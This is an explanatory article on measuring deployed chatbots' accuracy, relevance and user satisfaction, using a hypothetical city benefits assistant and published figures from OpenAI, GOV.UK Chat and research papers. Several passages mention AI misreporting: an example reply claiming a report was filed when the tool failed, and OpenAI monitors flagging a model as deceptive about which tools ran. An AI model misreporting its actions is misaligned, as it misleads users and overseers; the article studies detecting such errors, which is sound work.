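# Measuring a deployed chatbot's answers by live accuracy, relevance and user satisfaction

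## What is measured when a chatbot is monitored in use?

Companies and public bodies use chatbots built on large language models to answer questions from customers and citizens. After release, a chatbot's operator needs to know how good its answers are. Production monitoring means measuring how a released system behaves in real conversations with its users. Operators usually score samples of the chatbot's answers for accuracy and relevance, and collect ratings and other signs of whether users are satisfied.

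Engineers have long monitored ordinary software, mostly for things such as whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how often it fails. None of these measures whether an answer is true. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. They point out that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls, without any software error. There is little evidence that monitoring catches such failures. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, and only nine contain an evaluation in live production.

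### What a chatbot consists of and what its logs hold

The language model is only one part of a deployed chatbot. The operator also writes instructions, often called the system prompt, which the model receives with each conversation. These might tell it to answer only from official guidance. Most chatbots that answer questions about an organisation's own rules also have a search step that picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot may also have tools, which are programs the model can call, for instance to look up a case or submit a form.

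GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, has most of these parts. It saves users from searching through 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the design. The model first classifies the request (as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance, for example) and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. For a question about guidance, a search by meaning finds matching passages, and a second ranking favours current and authoritative pages. The model then writes an answer from those passages. Separate filters block inappropriate questions and check the answers.

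The user sees the same false sentence whether the page is out of date, the search retrieved the wrong page, or the model misread the right one. Naveed and colleagues therefore want operators to assess retrieval separately from the writing of the answer.

What an operator can measure depends on the logs. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data, and its *Gen AI* lists what a record of one exchange can contain. The record has fields for the model's name, the instructions, the chat history, the retrieved documents, each tool call with its result, and the answer. It can also hold an evaluation, with the name of a measure such as relevance, a score, a label such as "correct", and an explanation. The evaluation fields stay empty until a person or program has judged the answer.

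The text of the conversation may be missing too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. A benefits office has good reason to heed that warning, since people write to it about illness and debt. But an operator that does not keep the text can only count conversations, not check afterwards what the chatbot said in them.

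### Offline evaluation and production monitoring

Developers usually test a chatbot before release, and again before each change, on a fixed set of prompts outside live use, which is called offline evaluation. This is convenient because each prompt can come with a reference answer, one established as correct, so developers can check the chatbot's answer against it.

Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, built such a test almost entirely by machine. They had a language model write 300 questions with short expected answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles, then put the questions to a chatbot that could search the same articles. Three human annotators compared each reply with the expected answer, so they did not have to research the news themselves. They labelled 239 replies TRUE, 30 FALSE and 31 NOT GIVEN, which meant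 that the chatbot had declined to answer or did not address the question.

The questions are the weak point because a model wrote them from articles the chatbot could search, so the collection should contain an answer to every one. Real users leave out a fact the answer depends on, or ask about something no page covers. In the first public pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence, and sometimes they got no answer. The team responded by letting the chatbot ask clarifying questions (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

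Test conditions also differ from live ones in personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt depending on whether it is sent with no history or in a logged-in user's session, where the service personalises the model's behaviour. A better offline score also does not guarantee a better result with users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats the relationship between the two as something to estimate, by checking how well the effects of many comparable changes on the offline score predicted their effects on the live outcome.

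Production monitoring has the opposite strengths. The questions are exactly the ones people ask, but usually nobody has written down the right answers. In a table of methods in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI company's engineers list among the advantages of production monitoring that it provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform", and among its drawbacks that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both entries are right, since they use the phrase in two senses. Logs show what the chatbot did, and they do not show what it should have said. (The US standards agency NIST also counts missing reference data among the barriers to monitoring, in a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.)

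An operator can make an offline test more realistic by taking questions from the live chatbot's logs, having an expert write a reference answer to each, and adding the pairs to the test. These questions always come from past use, so they may differ from what users ask now.

### Five measures applied to one question

Suppose a city runs a benefits assistant, and a resident who receives a housing supplement asks it, "I've started a part-time job. Do I have to tell you, and by when?" The current rules say she must report the job within 10 days. The limit was 30 days until last year, and an old page with that figure is still in the document collection.

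There are at least five different things to ask about the reply she gets.

- **Accuracy**: are the claims in it true? A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself.
- **Groundedness**: do the documents given to the model support what the answer says?
- **Relevance**: does the answer address what she asked or needed?
- **Satisfaction**: is she content with it? An operator can ask her, or try to infer it from what she does next.
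- **Task success**: did she in fact accomplish what she came to do, by a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion? Here the check is whether the city's records show a report within 10 days.

The table gives five possible replies. The last two columns depend on the resident as well as the reply, so they show one plausible course of events.

| Reply and circumstances | Accurate | Grounded | Relevant | Satisfied | Task success |
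|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, within 10 days." The search found the current page. | yes | yes | yes | no, she hoped for longer | yes |
| "Yes, within 30 days." The search found the old page. | no | yes | yes | yes | no, she reports on day 25 |
| "Yes, within 10 days." The search found only pages on parking permits. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "The city pays the supplement on the first working day of the month." The search found the payments page. | yes | yes | no | no | no |
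| "Yes, within 10 days. I have reported it for you." The search found the current page, but the reporting tool returned an error. | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The 30-day reply is the troublesome one for an operator because it rests on a real page, addresses the question, and pleases the resident. She finds out about the mistake weeks after the conversation, perhaps when the city asks for money back. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found mistakes of this kind when it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots that sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to recognise that a policy had changed.

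In the last row, the reply doesn't match what actually happened. Anthropic's engineers draw the same distinction with a flight-booking assistant. The assistant may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A reviewer who reads only the reply would miss the error, which shows up in the tool's result.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. The five replies contain ten claims, if "yes" and the deadline count as one each, and two of the ten are false (the 30 days and the report that never went through). The error rate is therefore 20% by claim but 40% by answer, since two of the five replies contain a false claim. The two figures are equally correct, but a reader who does not know which one is reported can be off by a factor of two.

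Operators report several of these measures together. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service reported an accuracy of 90%, and an answer rate of 88% for questions within the assistant's scope. In a survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. Subject experts and automated tools produce the accuracy score. The scoring is strict because assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. The survey figures are based on much less evidence. The app study had 45 survey responses, so 64% would be about 29 people, and the published figures don't show whether the answers those people received were correct.

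### Proxies, and what makes a measure a good one

The city would most like to know about accuracy and task success, but without reference answers or access to case records, it has to use proxies. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of one that can't be measured. Groundedness can serve as a proxy for accuracy as long as the documents are right, and so can a thumbs-up if users can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Whether a measure is a proxy depends on its use. A satisfaction survey is a proxy when someone cites it as a sign that the answers are correct, but not when the operator just wants to know whether people like the service.

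A measure can give repeatable results (reliability) without measuring the intended thing (validity). *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term construct validity for whether a test "measures the phenomenon it intends to measure". For example, a groundedness check that compares the 30-day reply with the old page could pass it ten times out of ten. The check would be a reliable and valid measure of groundedness, but it would not be a valid measure of accuracy, because the reply it passes each time is wrong.

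Poor repeatability does limit validity, however. Suppose an operator scores the same answers twice and the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 is no relationship. The random error in those scores weakens their correlation with anything else. Even against a target measured without error, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this calculation to personality tests. The result is only an upper limit, and although perfect repeatability raises it to 1, the actual correlation may still be zero.

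Repeatability is also easier for a chatbot operator to test, because it only requires scoring the same answers again. Testing whether a score tracks accuracy requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known, which live conversations lack.

### The benefits assistant in numbers

In this invented example, the city's assistant gives 20,000 answers a day, and 1,000 of them are wrong. An answer counts as wrong if at least one claim in it is false. The error rate per answer is therefore 5%, but the city does not know this.

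The city has 20,000 log records, and the 1,000 wrong answers look much like the others. They are fluent and mostly on topic, and many cite a real page. If an expert needs five minutes to check one answer against the rules, checking a day's answers takes about 1,670 hours, or a full working day for more than 200 people. So people can check only a sample. A random sample of 200 answers would contain ten wrong ones on average, and the checkers would still have to recognise them. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, could read all 20,000 overnight, but it would pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones.

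## How is accuracy measured when there is no reference answer?

The benefits assistant logs 20,000 answers a day with no reference answers to compare them with, so whoever checks them needs other evidence. The checker can use the current rules, the web or, more conveniently, the passages that the search step gave to the model. Without any documents, the checker can still ask the model the same question several more times and see whether the answer changes.

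### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a checker first splits it into individual statements. OpenAI uses automated graders for this and includes their instructions in an appendix to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. For an operator starting from live logs, the whole procedure has five steps.

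1. Draw a random sample of answers. Answers that users complained about, or that some other check picked out, will have a different error rate from the rest.
2. Split each answer into claims. OpenAI's instructions ask for self-contained sentences with names in place of pronouns. The grader should list a repeated claim only once, and skip fiction and anything unrelated to the question. In the example given, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims.
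3. Search for evidence. OpenAI's grader receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, and may run up to three web searches per claim.
4. Mark each claim as true, false or unsure, and keep the links and excerpts behind the verdict.
5. Compute the error rates, by claim and by answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce mistakes. Suppose the assistant writes, "If you receive the housing supplement, you must report a new job within 10 days." A careless split produces "You must report a new job within 10 days", which may be false for residents on other benefits. Under OpenAI's instructions, the grader should not count an error if the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original answer.

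The city also needs a rule for "unsure" verdicts, and this choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Say the city checks 200 answers containing 800 claims. The grader marks 760 claims true, 14 false and 26 unsure, and the 14 false claims fall in 10 answers. If the city leaves out the unsure claims, the error rate is 1.8% by claim (14 of 774) and 5% by answer (10 of 200). If it counts them as false, the rate by claim rises to 5% (40 of 800), and the rate by answer could reach 18% (36 of 200) if each unsure claim is in a different answer that had no false claims.

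Web searches suit ChatGPT, whose users ask about all kinds of subjects. The city's grader would work better if it were given the city's current rules, some of which may not be online. No search can verify a claim such as "I have reported it for you", because the evidence is in the tool's result. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another way to look for false claims like this, using monitors that check a model's written reasoning. OpenAI ran them on traffic from a pre-release A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions. The monitors classed GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive 1.6% of the time. That category includes false statements about which tools had run, and invented facts and citations.

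### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI measured the accuracy of four models, with web browsing enabled, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader, also with web access, checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. The two new models were gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers and succeeded o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. The results come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

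| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The prompts represent real ones, but the models answered them for the test, so this is not quite production monitoring, despite the chart's title. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) names two weaknesses of a similar replay that the company uses for safety. The mix of conversations changes over time, and the context in which people asked is difficult to rebuild.

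The two error rates also use different standards. A claim counts as wrong if it contains any error, minor or major, but an answer counts as wrong only if it contains a major one. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers were wrong by these standards. Its answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in total. If errors fell on claims independently, about 29% of answers (1 − 0.955^7.5) would contain at least one. The reported 4.8% is much lower, so most of the errors were minor, or they clustered in a few answers, or both.

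Counting correct claims helps reveal whether a model looks accurate only because it says little. A model that replied to everything with one safe sentence would score very well on both error rates but be of little use. The table shows a much milder case of this, with gpt-5-main making 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o. The figures imply about 1.0 wrong claims in an average GPT-4o answer and 0.63 in one from gpt-5-main. If gpt-5-main had made as many claims as GPT-4o while keeping its lower error rate, it would have made about 0.75 wrong claims per answer. By this estimate, roughly a third of the improvement comes from saying less. Saying less is no loss if the missing claims were padding, but a count of correct claims can't show whether they were.

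The reverse happened with GPT-5.5. On a set of especially difficult conversations, OpenAI found that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. The benefits assistant could show the same effect. If errors in its claims were independent, a version that made ten claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong would have an error in 40% of its answers. A new version that got only 4% wrong but made thirteen claims per answer would have an error in 41%.

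To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge whether the claims the grader had extracted were correct. They agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed, and it took this as grounds for trusting the grader. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 25% disagreement rate is higher than any claim error rate in the table. The agreement figure also doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors, and an operator would need that breakdown to correct the result. And since the people saw only claims the grader had extracted, the test could not detect claims it had left out. The comparison between the four models is more reliable than the error rates themselves, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on each model.

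Later figures give another reason not to rely on the absolute error rates. OpenAI repeated the measurement in December 2025 and found GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In five subject areas, including tax, law and current news, its error rate with browsing was below 1%. According to AIgazine, a news site that reported on the charts, the new round found errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers from the older gpt-5-thinking, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the August chart. If those readings are right, the same model's error rate fell by about three quarters when measured by claim but rose by about half when measured by answer. A change in the prompt set, the grader, the way answers were split or the model itself could explain this. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update of ChatGPT, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare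 its safety scores across cards, because graders and datasets change.

The choice of prompts has a large effect too. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 1% or fewer of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on three public tests of factual requests, against 4.5% on the ChatGPT-like prompts. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible but false statement by a model.) Grading may explain part of that gap, because OpenAI used o3 and the claim-listing procedure for the public tests but does not name the grader for the ChatGPT-like prompts.

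### Conversations that users had flagged

For its 2026 models, OpenAI also reports results on a more selective set of ChatGPT conversations, those in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes this set and two others, one of prompts that call for many facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An automated grader with web access scores all three by claim and by answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions.

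None of these percentages is an error rate in production, and OpenAI doesn't present them that way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the plainest warning, explaining that the flagged conversations are especially prone to errors, so rates on them "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

This kind of sample can be used to compare versions. Both versions answer the same prompts, so a difference between them is not due to one having had easier questions, but the difference holds only for those prompts. Suppose that 200 of the benefits assistant's 1,000 daily wrong answers are about things residents can see for themselves, such as the address of the local office, and 800 are about deadlines and amounts. Residents flag only errors of the first kind. If a new version halves the errors they flag and leaves the other 800 unchanged, the city would measure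 a 50% improvement on flagged conversations, while wrong answers in production would fall by 10%, from 1,000 to 900.

OpenAI's own results also vary with the prompts. The factual error rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models in the August 2026 update, was over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on high-stakes questions, but only about 30% lower on the flagged and fact-heavy sets. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an error rate roughly 60% lower on all three sets.

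The comparison is also biased towards the newer model. The collection consists of failures that users flagged in earlier models, so it can't include mistakes that only the new model makes. An operator who builds a test from old complaints should expect each new version to look somewhat better on it than it really is.

The Astra card adds a check for whether the new answer repeats the specific error that the user reported, alongside the check for any error. This gives the grader a known wrong statement to compare the answer with, in place of a correct reference answer. Recognising that statement should be easier than researching every claim, but the method assumes that the user was right to complain. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

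How far such results can be trusted depends on details that developers do not always publish. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that a hallucination rate in Astra's launch post, apparently from a separate test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. That number matters because a gap between 4.2% and 2% is about two items in a test of 100, which could be chance, but 220 items in a test of 10,000, which is too many to be chance.

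### Checking against the documents

The city's grader can check each answer against the passages that the search step retrieved for the question, which ChatGPT's grader often doesn't have. A groundedness check compares every claim in the answer with those passages and records whether they support it, contradict it or don't mention it. The groundedness score is the share of claims that the passages support. This takes much less work than searching the web because the evidence is already in the log, and the grader doesn't need to know benefits law.

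But the grader doesn't check whether the passages are correct, so the 30-day reply, which the model copied from last year's page, scores 100%. The only fault is that the document collection wasn't kept up to date. Improving the model doesn't help, because a model that follows its documents more closely also repeats their errors more reliably.

An operator can reduce the problem by giving the grader more than the retrieved text. If the search returned both the old page and the current one, a grader that stops at the first supporting passage will pass the 30-day answer, while one that also looks for contradictions will find the 10-day limit. If the search returned only the old page, the grader needs the page's date, the current rules, or both. This turns the groundedness check into a claim check against a well-chosen source.

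A groundedness check also fails some true answers, such as the 10-day reply that the model gave when it had been given only parking-permit pages, so it is more useful for locating faults than for estimating accuracy. When experts have found an answer to be wrong, a low groundedness score suggests that the fault is in the model's writing, while a high score suggests that it is in the documents or the search.

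### Asking the model again

Consistency checks do without documents. The assumption behind them is that a model which has learned a fact will state it every time, while a model that is making something up will vary. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this variation, goes back to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. As *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sets out, the checker draws a number of answers to the same prompt, with some randomness switched on, and groups those that mean the same. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the entropy is

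H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Two answers usually go in the same group if each implies the other. For example, "within 10 days" and "you have 10 days" go together. "Within 10 days, in writing" implies "within 10 days", but "within 10 days" doesn't imply that the answer must be in writing, so these go in separate groups. A small language model normally makes these comparisons.

Suppose the city tests its assistant by asking ten times how soon the resident must report her job. Six answers give 10 days, three give 30 days and one gives the end of the month. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

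The formula doesn't measure whether answers are true. If six answers gave 30 days and three gave 10, the entropy would still be 0.90. If all ten gave 30 days, it would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Low entropy therefore shows only that the model is consistent. High entropy is a reason for suspicion. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model names the capital of Canada as Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once, for an entropy of 1.04.

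*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various detectors tell a model's errors from its correct answers. The researchers put trivia and science questions with known answers to several open models and drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, one of the detectors, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

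Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong answers looked safer than the right ones. This happens because self-consistent errors, by definition, have an entropy of zero or close to it, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models grow, semantic entropy therefore can't detect a rising share of the remaining errors. The models in these tests had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind today's, so the trend may not continue, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse.

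Research from 2026 has improved detection mainly by adding other signals. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its test set, and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 measures, including semantic entropy and how stable the answer remains when the question is paraphrased. *From Tokens to Semantics* adds the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote, but reports that confident errors are still hard to identify when they recur in every sample. Tan and colleagues had some success by feeding each answer to a second language model and training a small classifier on the internal activity of both models. When classifiers were tested on a different question set from the one they were trained on, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The second model helps because models tend to make different errors.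 On the questions where one model made self-consistent errors, another consistently made the same errors only 9.6% of the time.

A single score for a detector does not carry over well to a new chatbot. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including one of answers written from retrieved documents, and found that effectiveness depended on the task and on the model. Some detectors need only the text of the answers, some need the word probabilities, and some need the model's internal activity, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't see. More access raised the best achievable scores without making good results dependable. (A language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels of right and wrong, so the benchmark has some grader error of its own.)

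If a chatbot works from documents and its search step retrieves the old page each time, all ten samples will give 30 days. A second model will probably give the same answer if it reads the same page. Tan and colleagues relied on models making different errors because they have learned different things, which offers little protection when the error comes from a source both models read.

### Abstentions

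A chatbot can also reply that it doesn't know, or refer the resident to the telephone line. These abstentions contain no false claims, so they cannot raise the error rate, and a city assistant that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. Abstentions therefore need to be counted separately.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. It compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with short answers. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gets three out of four questions wrong because it almost never abstains. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

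| Share of responses | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, among questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

All three ways of expressing the wrong answers are in use, and publications don't always make clear which one they mean. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, published a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter writer karozieminski points out that this rate excludes correct responses. It is how often the model made something up instead of abstaining when it didn't answer correctly. Since 57% of responses were correct, about 37% of all responses were wrong, rather than 86%, and the other 6% were abstentions.

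OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more heavily than abstentions. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention none, and a wrong answer loses k points. With k = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), so answering beats abstaining only if p exceeds k/(1 + k). A city that thinks one wrong deadline does as much harm as nine right ones do good would set k = 9, and would want its assistant to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Getting the assistant to follow this rule is harder than writing it down. Li and colleagues found that how well a model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied strongly between settings.

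In production, an operator would also want to know whether an abstention was justified, meaning that the collection had no page on the subject. The Government Digital Service reports an answer rate for GOV.UK Chat beside its accuracy. If these figures, 88% and 90%, applied to the same questions, about 79% of questions within the assistant's scope would get an accurate answer. The GPT-5 chart doesn't include an answer rate. Its count of correct claims would fall if a model abstained more often, but also if the model just gave shorter answers.

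### Checks before and after the user sees the answer

An operator can run a check while the user waits and hold back an answer that fails, or run it later on the logs. The table shows what each method would involve for the benefits assistant, assuming four claims per answer and ten samples for the consistency check.

| Check | Work for one answer | Before the user sees it? | Would it catch the 30-day reply? |
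|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | one grader call on passages already retrieved | yes, with a short delay | no, if the search found only the old page |
| Consistency | ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | possible, at a high price | no, if all ten rest on the old page |
| Claim check with searches | up to 12 searches, with a verdict on each claim | rarely | yes, if the grader finds the current rule |
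| Expert review | about five minutes | no | yes |

Cost rules out more methods than delay does. The ten samples can run in parallel, so the resident would wait only a little longer than for one answer, but the city would pay for 200,000 extra answers a day. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy always requires several samples, so the city could not eliminate this expense. Checking every claim would take up to 240,000 searches a day. Li and colleagues timed their detectors as well as scoring them, and concluded that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of the cost and that comparing detectors by accuracy alone is incomplete.

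Only a check before display protects the person who is asking. But if it wrongly flags a correct answer, a resident with a simple question gets a refusal instead. A false alarm in a later check only wastes a reviewer's time. A later check can also use evidence that did not exist during the conversation, such as a corrected page or the city's record of when the report arrived. It comes too late to help the resident unless the city writes to her, but it can lead the city to remove the old page before the next person asks.

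Most operators will want a quick check on every answer and an expert review of a sample. Part of that sample has to be random. Reviewing only the answers that the quick check flags would find more errors per hour of expert time, but it would miss the 30-day reply, which is grounded and consistent and so would never be flagged.

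## How is relevance measured, and what does a relevance score leave out?

An accurate answer can still be unhelpful, so operators score relevance as well as accuracy. Relevance covers three things. Document relevance means that the passages from the search step suit the question, answer relevance means that the reply addresses the question as asked, and purpose relevance means that the reply serves what the person is trying to do.

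Suppose a resident who has just found work asks, "How do I cancel my housing supplement?" The search finds the cancellation page, and the assistant explains the form correctly. Both the page and the answer are relevant to her question. But she wants to cancel only because she believes people with jobs can't receive the supplement, and at her wage she could keep it. A grader that sees only her question and the reply would probably miss this problem.

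### Scoring the documents

Document relevance is a measure from search engine research, in which assessors grade each document against a query. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts grade documents for 46 queries about the court's rules. The auditors graded a document as relevant if it answered the query directly and sufficiently, partially relevant if it only touched on the subject, and irrelevant if it did neither.

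An operator then has to combine the grades for one question into a score, which depends on the formula chosen. Say the assistant's search returns two useful passages followed by three about parking. Context precision, a common measure, finds the share of passages that are useful up to and including each useful one, then averages those shares. This search gets (1/1 + 2/2)/2, a perfect 1. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ragR* that passages ranked below the last useful one don't affect the result. Another measure, the share of retrieved sentences needed for the answer, might give the same search 0.2. Context recall is the share of claims in a reference answer that the passages support. Because it needs a reference answer, it's of little use on live questions.

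None of these formulas accounts for whether a rule is still in force. A grader would call the page with last year's 30-day limit relevant because it directly addresses the resident's question about her new job. The Brazilian collection records which rules the court has revoked, but the definitions of relevance don't mention revocation, and the language models that Fernandes and colleagues tested as graders received only the text.

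The search's own similarity score is no substitute for grading relevance. *HistoRAG* (2026) compared similarity scores with a language model's grades for 120 passages from readers' letters and found a rank correlation of only 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order. The paper notes that both sets of scores fell in narrow ranges, which probably weakened the correlation.

### Working backwards from the answer

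*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many tools use to measure answer relevance without a reference answer. A language model writes several questions that the chatbot's reply would answer, and the score measures how similar they are to the user's question.

The comparison uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. If q is the real question, g₁ to gₙ are the generated ones, and E stands for the embedding, then

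answer relevance = (1/n) × [cos(E(g₁), E(q)) + … + cos(E(gₙ), E(q))]

The cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. It can be negative, though the score usually falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose a resident asks, "What is the income limit for the housing supplement?" and the assistant replies, "The income limit is $1,800." From this reply the model might write "What is the income limit?", "How much can I earn?" and "What is the maximum income?" If their similarities to the real question are 0.88, 0.80 and 0.86, the score is the average, 0.85. If the assistant had instead replied, "The income limit is $2,100," the model would probably write the same three questions, and the score would again be 0.85. The figure is the only part of the reply that can be wrong, and the model usually leaves it out when turning the reply into a question. If the figure does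 appear in a generated question ("Is the limit $1,800?"), it can shift the score slightly, but the shift doesn't depend on whether the figure is correct. Es and colleagues say that the measure does not take factuality into account.

The method can detect when an answer leaves out part of the question. Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, gives the example of someone who asks where France is and what its capital is. If the reply is "France is in western Europe", the model can only generate questions about location, so the score drops.

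The score isn't a percentage of anything. In the same documentation, a direct answer to when the first Super Bowl took place scores 0.917, although no part of the answer is irrelevant. Very short replies may also score badly because, in the original version, the model that writes the questions sees only the reply. Given "Yes, within 10 days", it could write a question about a parcel when the user had asked about something else. An assistant that repeated the question in every reply would score higher without being more helpful.

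Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, they had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one, and two annotators chose the more relevant answer. The method matched the annotators' choice 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. Guessing would give 50%. So the method works to some extent on answers that were deliberately made incomplete.

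Rehman and colleagues ran a newer test with 90 questions about three documents. Their version of the method matched human ratings exactly for 80–90% of answers, depending on the document. A grader that always gave full marks would have matched more often, because the annotators gave full marks to every answer on two of the documents and to nearly every answer on the third. On the first two, the method marked down 10% of answers for one document and 20% for the other, though both annotators had found all of those answers fully relevant. On the third, the few answers that the annotators marked down were not the ones that the method marked down. The study had too few irrelevant answers to show whether the method can find them.

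### Scoring by rubric

The main alternative is a written rubric, which a person or an automated grader applies to the question and the reply together. Rehman and colleagues' annotators used a three-point rubric, scoring an answer 1 if it directly provided the requested information, 0.5 if it left out an important part or included a lot of irrelevant material, and 0 if it was off topic or evasive. They were instructed to judge relevance separately from correctness. Other rubrics use a scale of up to five points, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers.

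A rubric avoids the trouble with short replies, since the grader can see what "Yes, within 10 days" refers to. It also gives the operator specific wording to discuss when two raters disagree. The evidence is mixed on whether automated graders apply rubrics as people do. In *FinTrace* (2026), people and a language model scored task relevance from 1 to 5 in financial tasks. On measures where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.631, not much worse than the 0.709 among the people themselves.

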